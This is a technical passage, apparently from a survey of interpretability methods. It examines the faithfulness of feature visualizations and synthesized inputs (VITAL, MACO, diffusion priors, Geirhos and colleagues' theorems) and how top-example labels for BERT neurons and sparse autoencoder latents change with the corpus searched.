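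Spearman's correlation weights every neuron equally, regardless of how much it contributes to the classification. Suppose that 2 per cent of a layer's neurons determine the class, and that a photograph and a visualization both activate these neurons more than any others. If the activations of the other 98 per cent are unrelated between the two images, the correlation is only about 0.06, even though the same neurons activate the class unit in both cases.

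Pairs of photographs also share content that does not define the class. Most photographs of aeroplanes contain sky, for example, which raises S_same. A visualization that showed an aeroplane without sky would have a lower r, even though synthesis is supposed to isolate the aeroplane.

So a faithful visualization could fail the test, and "necessary" is too strong if the claim is only about what activates a class unit. The test does show that the network's internal state differs greatly between the two kinds of image, which matters to anyone who uses visualizations to trace a computation through the middle layers, but it cannot show whether the cause of the class unit's activation differs. Comparing contributions instead of activations would be more informative. So would removing the channels that photographs of a class depend on and checking whether the activation on the visualization also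 falls. Melander and colleagues studied photographs rather than visualizations, so the objection is possible but unconfirmed.

An unfaithful visualization could also pass the test of being processed like a photograph. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. Top corpus examples pass almost by definition, because they are photographs.

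### Starting the search from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies a version of the test to a search that starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise. The search maximizes

f(x) − λ·‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) is the list of activations in one of the network's early layers and λ controls how closely the result must follow the photograph. Random crops and added noise keep the search from relying on tiny patterns, much as random shifts do in ordinary feature visualization.

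Ordinary visualizations again had low similarity to photographs in most layers. The accentuated images had high similarity, and on average they resembled photographs of the class even more than those photographs resembled each other. With λ = 0 they lost this advantage and the results became more like those of ordinary visualizations, while a very large λ gave high similarity in early layers but lower similarity in later ones. Activation maximization can therefore produce images that the network processes much as it processes photographs. However, the high similarity in early layers is expected, because the search starts from a photograph and is penalized for changing early activations.

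A synthesized image can mislead even when the network processes it as it processes photographs. In one example, the search started from a photograph of an iguana and changed it substantially to maximize the "school bus" unit. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the original photograph, which in fact inhibited that unit. *Feature Accentuation* recommends showing the changes only where a separate method finds that the original photograph influenced the feature, and warns that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations. VITAL, a method from 2025, instead steers the search towards activation statistics typical of photographs.

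### What a maximum reveals about other inputs

The theoretical part of *Don't trust your eyes* concerns what a person can infer about a feature from its visualizations alone. Let each input value lie between 0 and 1. A perfect search for the feature's minimum and maximum returns

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

which contains the two inputs and the activations on them. This is more than most visualizations provide. A person who sees Φ(f) forms some expectation of the activation on every other input. Geirhos and colleagues represent this by a rule D, which turns Φ(f) into a guessed function g = D(Φ(f)). The error is the largest gap between the guess and the truth:

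error = max over x of |f(x) − g(x)|

As in the earlier linear example, always guessing the midpoint keeps the error within half the range, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error. The main theorem makes this precise for neural networks. For every rule D and every f, there is another function f′ of the same kind, with Φ(f′) = Φ(f), on which D's error is at least half the range.

Two functions of a single variable show why:

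f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while f₂ reaches 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Since the search can return the same result for both, a rule has to make the same guess for both, and any guess at x = 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The functions also differ elsewhere, with an average gap of 0.5 over the whole interval.

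These functions have flat stretches, so their minimum or maximum is not unique, but the argument does not depend on this. For example, x¹⁰ and x^(1/10) rise all the way from 0 to 1, and at x = 0.5 they equal about 0.001 and 0.93.

Knowing more about f can help, but most of the assumptions that Geirhos and colleagues considered do not help enough:

| What is known about f | Share of f's range below which no rule can guarantee the error |
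|---|---|
| It is a neural network | 1/2 |
| It consists of linear pieces | 1/2 |
| It never decreases, or never increases | 1/2 |
| It is linear with several input variables | 1/2 |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | 1/4 |
| Its steepness is at most L | 1/2, unless L is small |
| It is linear with one input variable | 0 |
| It is constant | 0 |

They also considered the easier task of deciding whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Here too, no rule is reliable for neural networks, piecewise linear functions, or even convex functions.

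The limit on steepness is the most interesting assumption, because it could hold to some degree. It requires

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the largest change in any single input value. Suppose again that f is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If L = 1, f has to be the straight line f(x) = x, and the two extremes determine it completely. If L = 1.2, f(0.5) must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Once L reaches 2, f(0.5) can be anything from 0 to 1.

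Ordinary image classifiers are much steeper than this. Adversarial changes of 4/255 or less to each pixel value can often raise a class's probability from near 0 to near 1, which requires an L of at least about 255/4 ≈ 64. Training against such changes makes a network less steep, which fits the earlier finding that synthetic images helped people more on a network trained this way. Some photographs even activate units in such a network slightly more than visualizations do. But adversarial training doesn't make visualizations trustworthy. Geirhos and colleagues gave the units of one layer in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy fell only from 63.9 to 63.8 per cent.

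They also found what they call preliminary evidence of a link between simplicity and human performance. Among 84 units of Inception V1, those whose gradient changed direction less during the first steps of a search from a photograph were easier for people to interpret (correlation −0.36 between the angle and people's scores). A measure of how straight the whole path was showed no relation to the scores.

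### How much the theorems rule out

People's better-than-chance predictions from synthetic images are compatible with these worst-case theorems. For every feature that a person reads correctly, some other possible feature with the same visualization would fool them, but that other feature may never arise in practice, so the theorems do not show that visualizations mislead about most features. If training mostly produces features that respond in a graded way to the pattern in their visualizations, a person who expects this will usually be right.

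Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are not exotic, because a tiny network can compute f₁ or f₂ and there are families of similar functions. One version of the theorem covers networks that fit their training data as well as possible. In the proof, though, they construct the data to suit the counterexample, so the theorem shows that some dataset would produce a misleading feature, not that ImageNet does. How often ordinary training produces such features is unknown, and Geirhos and colleagues think that finding out would require solving large open problems in learning theory.

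The theorems also apply to top corpus examples. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly nearby, so they give no theoretical reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images. The reasons to prefer photographs are the experimental results and the fact that photographs come from the distribution people usually care about.

A more practical limitation is that the theorems apply only to someone who has nothing but the visualization. A researcher with access to the network can compute f(x) for any image and so check a guess against photographs, as Olah and colleagues did with the fur detector. On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using visualizations in this way, to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them.

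### Replacing the maximum with a distribution

A better prior does not fully solve the problem of relying on a single image. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticize activation maximization partly because its result can differ from typical images. In high dimensions, even the most probable input is atypical. If an image consisted of 150,528 independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image would be all zeros. Yet almost every image drawn from the distribution would be about √150,528 ≈ 388 away from it.

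Zhou and colleagues propose describing a feature by how it shifts the natural distribution p. Among all distributions with a given average activation, they choose the one closest to p, in the sense of having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. That distribution has the form

q(x) = p(x) · e^(β·f(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly q favours high activations and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Samples from q are natural inputs in roughly their usual proportions, except that inputs with higher activations appear more often.

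In the earlier example f = x₁ + 3·x₂, activation maximization attributed most of f to x₂, although x₁ causes most of the variation on natural data. Sampling from q with β = 5 instead raises the average of x₁ from 0.50 to 0.81 and the average of 3·x₂ from 0.15 to 0.19. About 89 per cent of the increase in f comes from x₁, so samples from q would show roughly how f ordinarily behaves.

Zhou and colleagues also find faults in top corpus examples, which they treat as samples from p restricted to inputs with activations above a cut-off. High activations are rare, so most of these examples may lie just above the cut-off. If the excess over the cut-off is exponentially distributed with mean 1, for instance, 63 per cent of the examples are within one unit of it. Raising the cut-off slightly can then replace many of the examples and seem to change what the feature means.

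Sampling from q requires a good model of p. Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, so the result also depends on what that model has learned about how images look. Because q keeps the correlations of natural data, samples for a feature that detects feathers would still mostly show birds.

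## Images matched to the activation statistics of real photographs

The regularizers in *Feature Visualization* use only simple facts about photographs, such as how strong each frequency usually is. Later methods build much more knowledge of photographs into the search to try to produce pictures that people can recognize. VITAL fits an image to the activations that a set of real photographs produces throughout the network, instead of maximizing the feature's activation.

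### Generators and fixed spectra

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched over the inputs of an image generator instead of over pixels. The generator G turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into an image that looks as much like an ImageNet photograph as possible. For a feature f, they looked for the code y that maximizes

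f(G(y)) − λ·‖y‖

and kept each entry of y within a range based on real photographs. The search can return only images that G can draw, which rules out noise but also anything that G draws badly. Faces of people and animals came out poorly, for example. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* adds that the results have little variety and resemble the photographs that activate the unit most.

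*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which imposes a much weaker constraint. Each of the waves that make up an image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over natural images and searches only over the phases, which people rely on most to recognize objects. High-frequency waves therefore cannot grow during the search, whereas the older frequency scaling only slowed their growth.

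Fel and colleagues tested MACO by giving 174 people the task of judging partly covered photographs, using output units of three networks. People made the correct choice significantly more often with MACO's images than with ordinary visualizations, which were not significantly better than no images. No group saw photographs as references.

### How VITAL builds an image

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, begin by choosing reference images. For a class unit, these are 50 random training photographs of the class. For a unit in an intermediate layer, they cut the training photographs into patches, measure the unit's average activation on each patch, and keep the top 50 from different photographs, so these patches are effectively the unit's top corpus examples.

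The network then processes the references, and VITAL records the activations of every channel at every position in several layers. In ResNet-50 it uses five stages, from the first convolution to the last block.

The loss compares these activations with those of the generated image, one channel at a time. Let z₁, …, z_P be a channel's activations at the P positions of the generated image, and let r(p) be the rank of z_p among them, counting from the smallest. Let t_k be the k-th smallest activation in a reference image, averaged over all references. The channel's loss is

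L = (1/P) · Σ (z_p − t_r(p))²

where the sum runs over all positions. Suppose a channel has four positions and there are two references, with activations (6, 0, 1, 3) and (1, 4, 0, 1). Sorted, they are (0, 1, 3, 6) and (0, 1, 1, 4), so the target values are t = (0, 1, 2, 5). If the generated image has activations (2, 9, 4, 7), the smallest value, 2, is paired with 0, then 4 with 1, 7 with 2, and 9 with 5. The loss is

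L = (2² + 4² + 3² + 5²) / 4 = 54/4 = 13.5

and gradient descent lowers all four activations, whereas activation maximization on this channel would raise them. VITAL averages this loss over channels, adds up the layers and includes small penalties against noise. An image for a class unit takes about 40 seconds, and one for an intermediate unit takes two to three minutes.

The loss discourages the repeated patterns common in ordinary visualizations, because an image full of dog noses has high activations at too many positions. But sorting discards the positions, so in the example, activations of (0, 5, 1, 2) and (5, 0, 2, 1) both give a loss of zero. The loss also treats each channel separately, so it does not directly require an eye to appear next to fur. Features in later layers do respond to such combinations, which restores some of the structure. The supplement to *VITAL* shows poor results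 for complex scenes such as an ambulance. It also shows a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure.

Averaging the references can create a target that fits none of them. If one reference has activations (0, 0, 0, 8) and another has (8, 8, 8, 8), the target is (4, 4, 4, 8). This could happen when a class contains both distant views and close-ups. One remedy, tried in the supplement, is to group the photographs by similarity and make a separate image for each group.

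For intermediate units, Görgün and colleagues also weight the activations by relevance, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from a unit's activation to estimate how much each earlier activation contributed to it. VITAL then matches the products of activation and relevance. If a unit detects beaks, a channel that responds to grass may be active in most of the unit's reference images, but the channel's relevance should be near zero, so the generated image doesn't have to include grass.

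Class images normally omit this weighting. When Görgün and colleagues added it for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, only the cap and the colour of its spores remained. They describe a trade-off between images that people can interpret and images that are faithful to what the network uses. For class units, their standard version favours interpretability.

### Results on five networks

Görgün and colleagues tested whether CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, could identify each image's class from the 1,000 in ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images CLIP identified correctly. The photographs are ones the network under study had classified correctly.

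| Network | Photographs | VITAL | MACO | Earlier frequency-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 65.7 | 63.5 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.6 | 58.7 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 17.5 | 10.3 |

The last two networks are vision transformers. VITAL does not use CLIP to make its images, so these results are good evidence that the images are recognizable.

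Other scores are less informative. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29.4 per cent of MACO's, but VITAL's loss almost guarantees a high score. ResNet-50 computes its class scores by averaging each channel of the last block over all positions and taking a weighted sum of the averages. If the generated image matches the targets exactly, each channel's average equals the average over the references. In the example with four positions, the targets average 2, which is also the mean of the two references' averages, 2.5 and 1.5. Every class score is then the average of the references' scores, and the average over 50 photographs of tigers will nearly always be highest for "tiger", so the accuracy mainly shows that the fitting worked. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the references, ResNet-50 still classified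 99.9 per cent of the images as intended, while CLIP's accuracy fell to 47.3 per cent.

For 90 intermediate units of ResNet-50, the supplement compares synthesized images with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. A score of 0.5 means that neither kind tends to activate the unit more strongly. VITAL scored 0.56, roughly as expected for images fitted to such photographs. MACO scored 0.26 and the earlier frequency-based search 0.31, so their images usually activated the units less than the photographs did. These low scores are surprising for methods that maximize activation, since synthetic images activated Inception V1's channels far more strongly than photographs did.

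The comparison may understate how well MACO works. Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers recognized 82 to 97 per cent of the MACO images they made from a similar network, ResNet50V2. In Görgün and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 recognized only 29.4 per cent of the MACO images made from ResNet-50 itself. The image sizes also differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that MACO can perform better than it did in the VITAL experiments.

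### Studies with people

Fifty-eight participants rated how well images matched a class name and how well images of intermediate units matched photographs that activate those units. They also described class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. Görgün and colleagues scored the descriptions by their similarity to the true class name, with a maximum of 1, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than that of any other method.

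The free-description task provides the most convincing evidence, because participants had no hint of the answer. The ratings against photographs are weaker evidence, because VITAL fits its images to the same kind of photographs. These ratings measure whether people judge the fit successful, but they don't test whether the image helps anyone predict the unit's behaviour.

Another 42 people took a multiple-choice test modelled on the earlier prediction experiments. For class units, they were right 100 per cent of the time with VITAL, 92.9 per cent with MACO and 90.5 per cent with the frequency-based search. For intermediate units, the figures were 95.2, 88.9 and 87.3 per cent. Each method received 42 answers for class units and 126 for intermediate units, so VITAL led MACO by three answers on class units and eight on intermediate units. Like Fel and colleagues' study, this one compared only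 synthesis methods. Photographs were better references than synthetic images in the experiments on Inception V1, and nobody has tested VITAL against photographs.

### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise over many steps, and usually produces much more realistic images than the generators of 2016. *DiG-IN* (2023) adjusts the inputs of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion until the image activates a neuron. Its images can activate a neuron more strongly than any training photograph does. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt instead and leaves the diffusion model unchanged.

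A search over prompts can find only images that words can convey to the generator. Zhou and colleagues tried *DEXTER* on one sparse autoencoder latent of DINOv3, a vision network that learns without labels. DEXTER's best image had an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Their method, EnergyDPS (2026), uses no text. At each denoising step, it computes the latent's activation on the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image and takes a small step along the activation's gradient. This samples from the distribution q, which favours natural images with high activations.

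Four people and two AI models rated the results for 100 latents, scoring from 1 to 4 how clearly a set of four images showed a shared concept. The human average was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, another method that optimizes prompts. Individual human raters' averages for EnergyDPS ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. The scores don't measure whether the latent detects the shared concept.

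### What the prior contributes

A realistic picture may reflect the generator's training data rather than what the feature detects. Fel and colleagues avoided generators because they consider it impossible to separate the two contributions.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. They then visualized all three networks with the same generator, which had learned from ordinary photographs. Units for altered classes produced images with cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, while units for ordinary classes often produced normal-looking images.

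The generator therefore didn't force every result to look like an ordinary photograph. But these alterations affect the whole image, and the experiment doesn't show whether a generator adds smaller things that usually accompany an object. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the image for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of lawn mowers on lawns might add the grass by itself.

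Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces and visualized the same 100 latents. The score on one automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above MACO's 0.42, and the score on another hardly changed. A model trained only on faces is a poor source of pictures for most latents, so high scores on these measures are weak evidence that an image explains a latent.

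In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the search towards both a latent and a text description of a great white shark. As they strengthened the text guidance, the content of the images changed greatly, although the latent's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against adding other goals to the search. The result also shows that very different images can produce similar activations, so without the text, the diffusion model determines much of what appears in the image.

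A prior can also exclude informative images. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need an unnatural spectrum to show a spurious feature, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

### What VITAL adds to its reference photographs

VITAL has no separate generator, but its references play a similar role. The objection is especially strong for class units, because the standard loss stops at the last block, before the class unit's weights, and VITAL chooses its references by dataset label. If someone swapped the weights of the "tiger" and "goldfish" units, VITAL would still produce a tiger for the unit labelled "tiger". Running either that image or an ordinary photograph of a tiger through the network would reveal the swap.

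The realistic look of the images isn't evidence about the unit either. Görgün and colleagues took their loss from research on style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. *In the light of feature distributions* (Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler, 2021) explains that this research treats style as a distribution of activations, so matching the distribution reproduces the style. The network may not need training for this. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) studied networks with random weights, and according to *Texture synthesis via projection onto multiscale, multilayer statistics* (2021), a single layer of random filters of several sizes is enough to synthesize high-quality textures.

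This suggests a control that researchers already use for attribution methods, which credit a prediction to parts of its input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes replacing the network's weights with random values and checking that the explanation changes substantially. For VITAL, the reference photographs should stay the same while the weights change. Any content that still appears in the images comes from the photographs and the procedure, not from what the network has learned.

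Intermediate units allow a more specific control because they affect the image through both the choice of patches and the relevance weights. One could keep a beak detector's patches but use the relevance weights of another unit that is active on them, such as a grass detector, and compare the result with the original image. If the two images look alike, the relevance weights add nothing and the image only summarizes the patches. If the original shows beaks and the new image shows grass, VITAL has separated properties that appear together in the photographs.

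The decisive test would measure whether VITAL's image helps people who already have the reference patches. One group would see only the patches, a second would see the patches and VITAL's image, and a third would see the patches and an image made with the wrong unit's relevance weights. All three would then predict the unit's activations on new photographs that show either beaks or grass, but not both. VITAL's image adds information about the unit only if the second group predicts better than both of the others.

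Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, ran a similar comparison for a different method. They take a photograph, change the activation of one sparse autoencoder latent, and turn the edited activations back into an image with a trained decoder. If h is the list of activations at one patch, z the latent's activation and w its direction, the edit is

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

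so γ = 1 changes nothing, a smaller γ weakens the latent and a larger one strengthens it. The decoder is a strong prior too, but it draws both the weakened and the strengthened version, so most of what it adds by habit should appear in both, and the difference between them is better evidence about the latent than either image alone.

GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, then had to predict which of two similar photographs activated a latent more strongly. The test covered 1,000 latents, with five pairs each. For DINOv3 latents on a dataset of bird photographs, its accuracy was 66.3 per cent with top corpus examples alone and 68.2 per cent with the edited images added. Adding photographs with low activations instead raised accuracy to 73.0 per cent, and adding both raised it to 74.8 per cent. Across three datasets of birds and cars and two vision networks, adding the edited images to the top examples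 improved accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. On ImageNet, the edited images lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for DINOv3 and raised it by 0.5 points for the other network, SigLIP 2. Synthesized images can therefore improve predictions based on top corpus examples, but photographs with low activations improved them more in all these comparisons.

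## BERT neurons whose meaning changes with the corpus searched

In the image experiments, photographs were usually better guides to a feature than synthetic images. Real text can still mislead, because the top examples for a neuron depend on the corpus searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons that seem to have one clear meaning in questions from a website and quite different ones in Wikipedia and in novels.

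### One neuron, three meanings

BERT adds a special token to the start of every sentence, and researchers often use the last layer's 768 activations at that token to represent the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed these activations for 624,712 texts from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 texts from Wikipedia at large, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

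The Quora questions that most activate neuron 221 are about the meaning of a song. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences, including one about the Battle of Britain, begin with a date. In the novels, the top sentences are about people taking out objects, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 25 neurons and 33 random directions. Two annotators looked at each list of ten top sentences and noted any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They also judged lists of ten random sentences, without knowing which lists were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the lists of random sentences. Patterns were about as common for random directions as for neurons, so a clear pattern is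 no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. They don't report how often a pattern from one corpus was missing from another, but one of their other measurements allows a rough estimate. They sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether each of 915 tokens became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, from one group to the next. If a token's five frequencies were in random order, it would pass this test with probability 2/5!, or about 1.7 per cent.

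In the novels, 27.0 per cent of neuron–token pairs showed a steady trend. Only 8.6 per cent of pairs showed one in the same direction in both the novels and Wikipedia at large, so about 32 per cent (8.6/27.0) of the trends in the novels also held in Wikipedia. About 15 per cent would have matched if the trends in the two corpora were unrelated. About 6 per cent of the trends in the novels held in all four corpora. BERT therefore has some directions with a stable meaning, but most trends found in one corpus do not hold in another. The estimate is probably too low for rare tokens, because a token that occurs 100 times has only about 20 occurrences per group, few enough for chance variation to hide a real trend.

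### Why every corpus gives a clear answer

Bolukbasi and colleagues say the illusion arises partly because the corpora cover different parts of the space of possible activations. A simple linear classifier could distinguish most of the corpora using only the activations.

Suppose a feature's activation is the first of two coordinates, f = h₁, and h₂ mainly separates Quora from Wikipedia. Quora questions about songs lie at (3, 0) and other Quora questions at (1, 0). Wikipedia sentences that begin with a date lie at (3, 10) and other Wikipedia sentences at (1, 10). The highest activation in each corpus is 3, but the top results are all questions about songs in Quora and all sentences that begin with a date in Wikipedia. The Quora search therefore shows that the feature is highest for songs among Quora questions, which is not enough to conclude that it detects songs.

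Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the lists of top sentences look coherent because BERT places sentences with similar content close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to share a topic. They tested this by comparing the distances among a feature's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026) than when they had not (0.010), though both values are low on a scale that runs to 1. The explanation also fits the finding that random directions look as meaningful as neurons.

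Annotators contributed as well, since people can see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per list and another 1.6.

Unusual sentences also appear in many neurons' top-ten lists. The 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from the rest fill 48 per cent of the places, and one question about a rap lyric is on the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10 per cent.

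Merging two corpora before searching would usually hide the pattern found in one of them. For each neuron and each pair of corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations, and the ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other, so the top ten from a combined search would all come from a single corpus.

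The patterns differ even between Wikipedia and a collection of novels, the two parts of BERT's training data, so unfamiliar text is not the only cause of the illusion.

### Searching for words with a smooth relaxation

Synthesis can find inputs that no corpus contains, but gradient search needs inputs that can change gradually, and words are discrete. Poerner and colleagues therefore let each position in a five-word input hold a mixture of words. The search adjusts a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pᵥ that add up to 1. The network then receives the average of the words' vectors, weighted by these probabilities. However, the best mixture may be an even blend of many words, which is unlike anything the network normally receives.

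The *Gumbel-softmax relaxation* pushes the mixture towards a single word. It adds random noise gᵥ to the logarithm of each probability and computes new weights:

gᵥ = −log(−log rᵥ)

wᵥ = exp((log pᵥ + gᵥ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Each rᵥ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over all words j. With this kind of noise, word v gets the largest weight with probability exactly pᵥ. The temperature τ controls how much the largest weight exceeds the others. Suppose two words have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and draw noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The second word's weight is about 0.60 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.1. The search starts with a high τ, so that gradients can be used to compare many words, and gradually lowers it until the network's input is close to real words.

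Poerner and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on image captions, not on BERT. One half predicts the next word and the other half predicts what the picture looks like. The Gumbel-softmax search produced higher activations than a corpus search, but the other gradient searches they tried, including one with plain softmax, produced lower ones.

This search produced the mixture of horse and motorcycle words for the "race" neuron, whose best caption sequence mentioned only a horse. Sajjad and colleagues cite the neuron as one that seemed to be about "horse racing" but turned out to be about "racing" in general. But the network learned from captions, so the corpus probably contains captions that connect motorcycles with races. A search that reports only the best sequence would miss them, though a longer list might include them.

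Synthesis has a clearer advantage in testing function words such as "under" and "an", because almost every caption contains some. For the neuron that predicts "umbrella", synthesis produced "campbell lawn raincoat under an", with an activation of 17.54, compared with 13.28 for the best caption. The words "under an" come just before the predicted word, although the rest of the input is nonsense. Inputs synthesized for the half of the network that predicts pictures rarely contained function words. Poerner and colleagues conclude that the half that predicts words has learned some syntax.

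### Inputs that are not words

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the search produce real words. They gave BERT a one-word input between its usual start and end tokens and let the search set that word's 30,522 vocabulary entries to any values. They did this for 924 neurons across BERT's 12 layers.

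The synthesized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the real word that most activated each neuron. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was only 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7 per cent of the neurons, the word nearest the synthesized input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

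Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words. They call the synthesized inputs "maximally faithful" interpretations, though they acknowledge that the inputs may be adversarial. The inputs may be faithful to the function the neuron computes, but BERT never receives such inputs in use. The comparison also uses only isolated words, and a word in a sentence might activate a neuron more strongly than any word alone.

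They had more success with groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they picked the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation on any word, and searched for an input that activated the whole group. With 10 neurons, the word nearest to the result was never the original word, but with 250 it was the original word 67 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that the test is partly circular, because the word determined which neurons were in the group. But it suggests that requiring many activations at once can work as a prior, much as VITAL's matching of many channels does for images.

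### Labels for sparse autoencoder latents

BERT's neurons may be an unusually bad case, since random directions in its last layer looked just as meaningful. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find directions with a more stable meaning. A language model usually writes a short label for each latent after reading some of the texts that activate it, so the labels could depend on the corpus too.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on two large text collections, RedPajama and the Pile. In a sample of 10 million tokens from RedPajama, 15 per cent of the latents were never active, compared with 1 per cent for the Pile. For the latents that were active, the choice of collection hardly affected how accurate their labels were. When another model used the labels to predict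 which texts activate a latent, its median score was 0.74 for RedPajama and 0.76 for the Pile, while random labels scored 0.51.

This is reassuring about the quality of labels, but both collections are broad mixtures of text, and they are much more alike than Quora and novels are. Similar scores also don't show that the labels agree. A label for neuron 221 based on Quora could predict its activations on Quora well, and a different label could do the same on Wikipedia.

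In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested labels on text unlike most of what a model has seen. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one script into the other without changing a word. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, and picked latents of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. The latents' labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes". The table shows how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

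| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to how the latents were selected, since every one had already been active on an English and a Russian version. Karne therefore treats the size of that gap as an upper limit. The selection doesn't affect the gap between the two scripts, and differences in meaning or wording cannot explain it. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that was active only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss.

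Serbian Cyrillic is natural text, but Serbian makes up less than 0.3 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public web archive. A list of top examples from such a corpus would rarely include Serbian Cyrillic. Karne suggests reading a label as a claim about the inputs a model has seen most. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a related problem, in which explanations mostly reflect top examples from one or a few languages and miss weaker activations in others.

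Some labels do carry over to another corpus. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent of Llama 3.1 8B that signals unsupported statements in answers based on retrieved documents. The description also fitted the latent's top examples in a corpus of chatbot conversations, and activations predicted from it had a correlation of 0.67 with the real ones. This result covers only one latent, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a case in which a feature for refusing requests, identified in chat data, failed to generalize to web text.

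### Choosing a corpus for the test

In practice, "the natural distribution" always means a particular collection of inputs. A fluency penalty also depends on one, because the language model used to measure cross-entropy learned what is probable from its training corpus. In vision, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that different datasets led to very different explanations of the same model.

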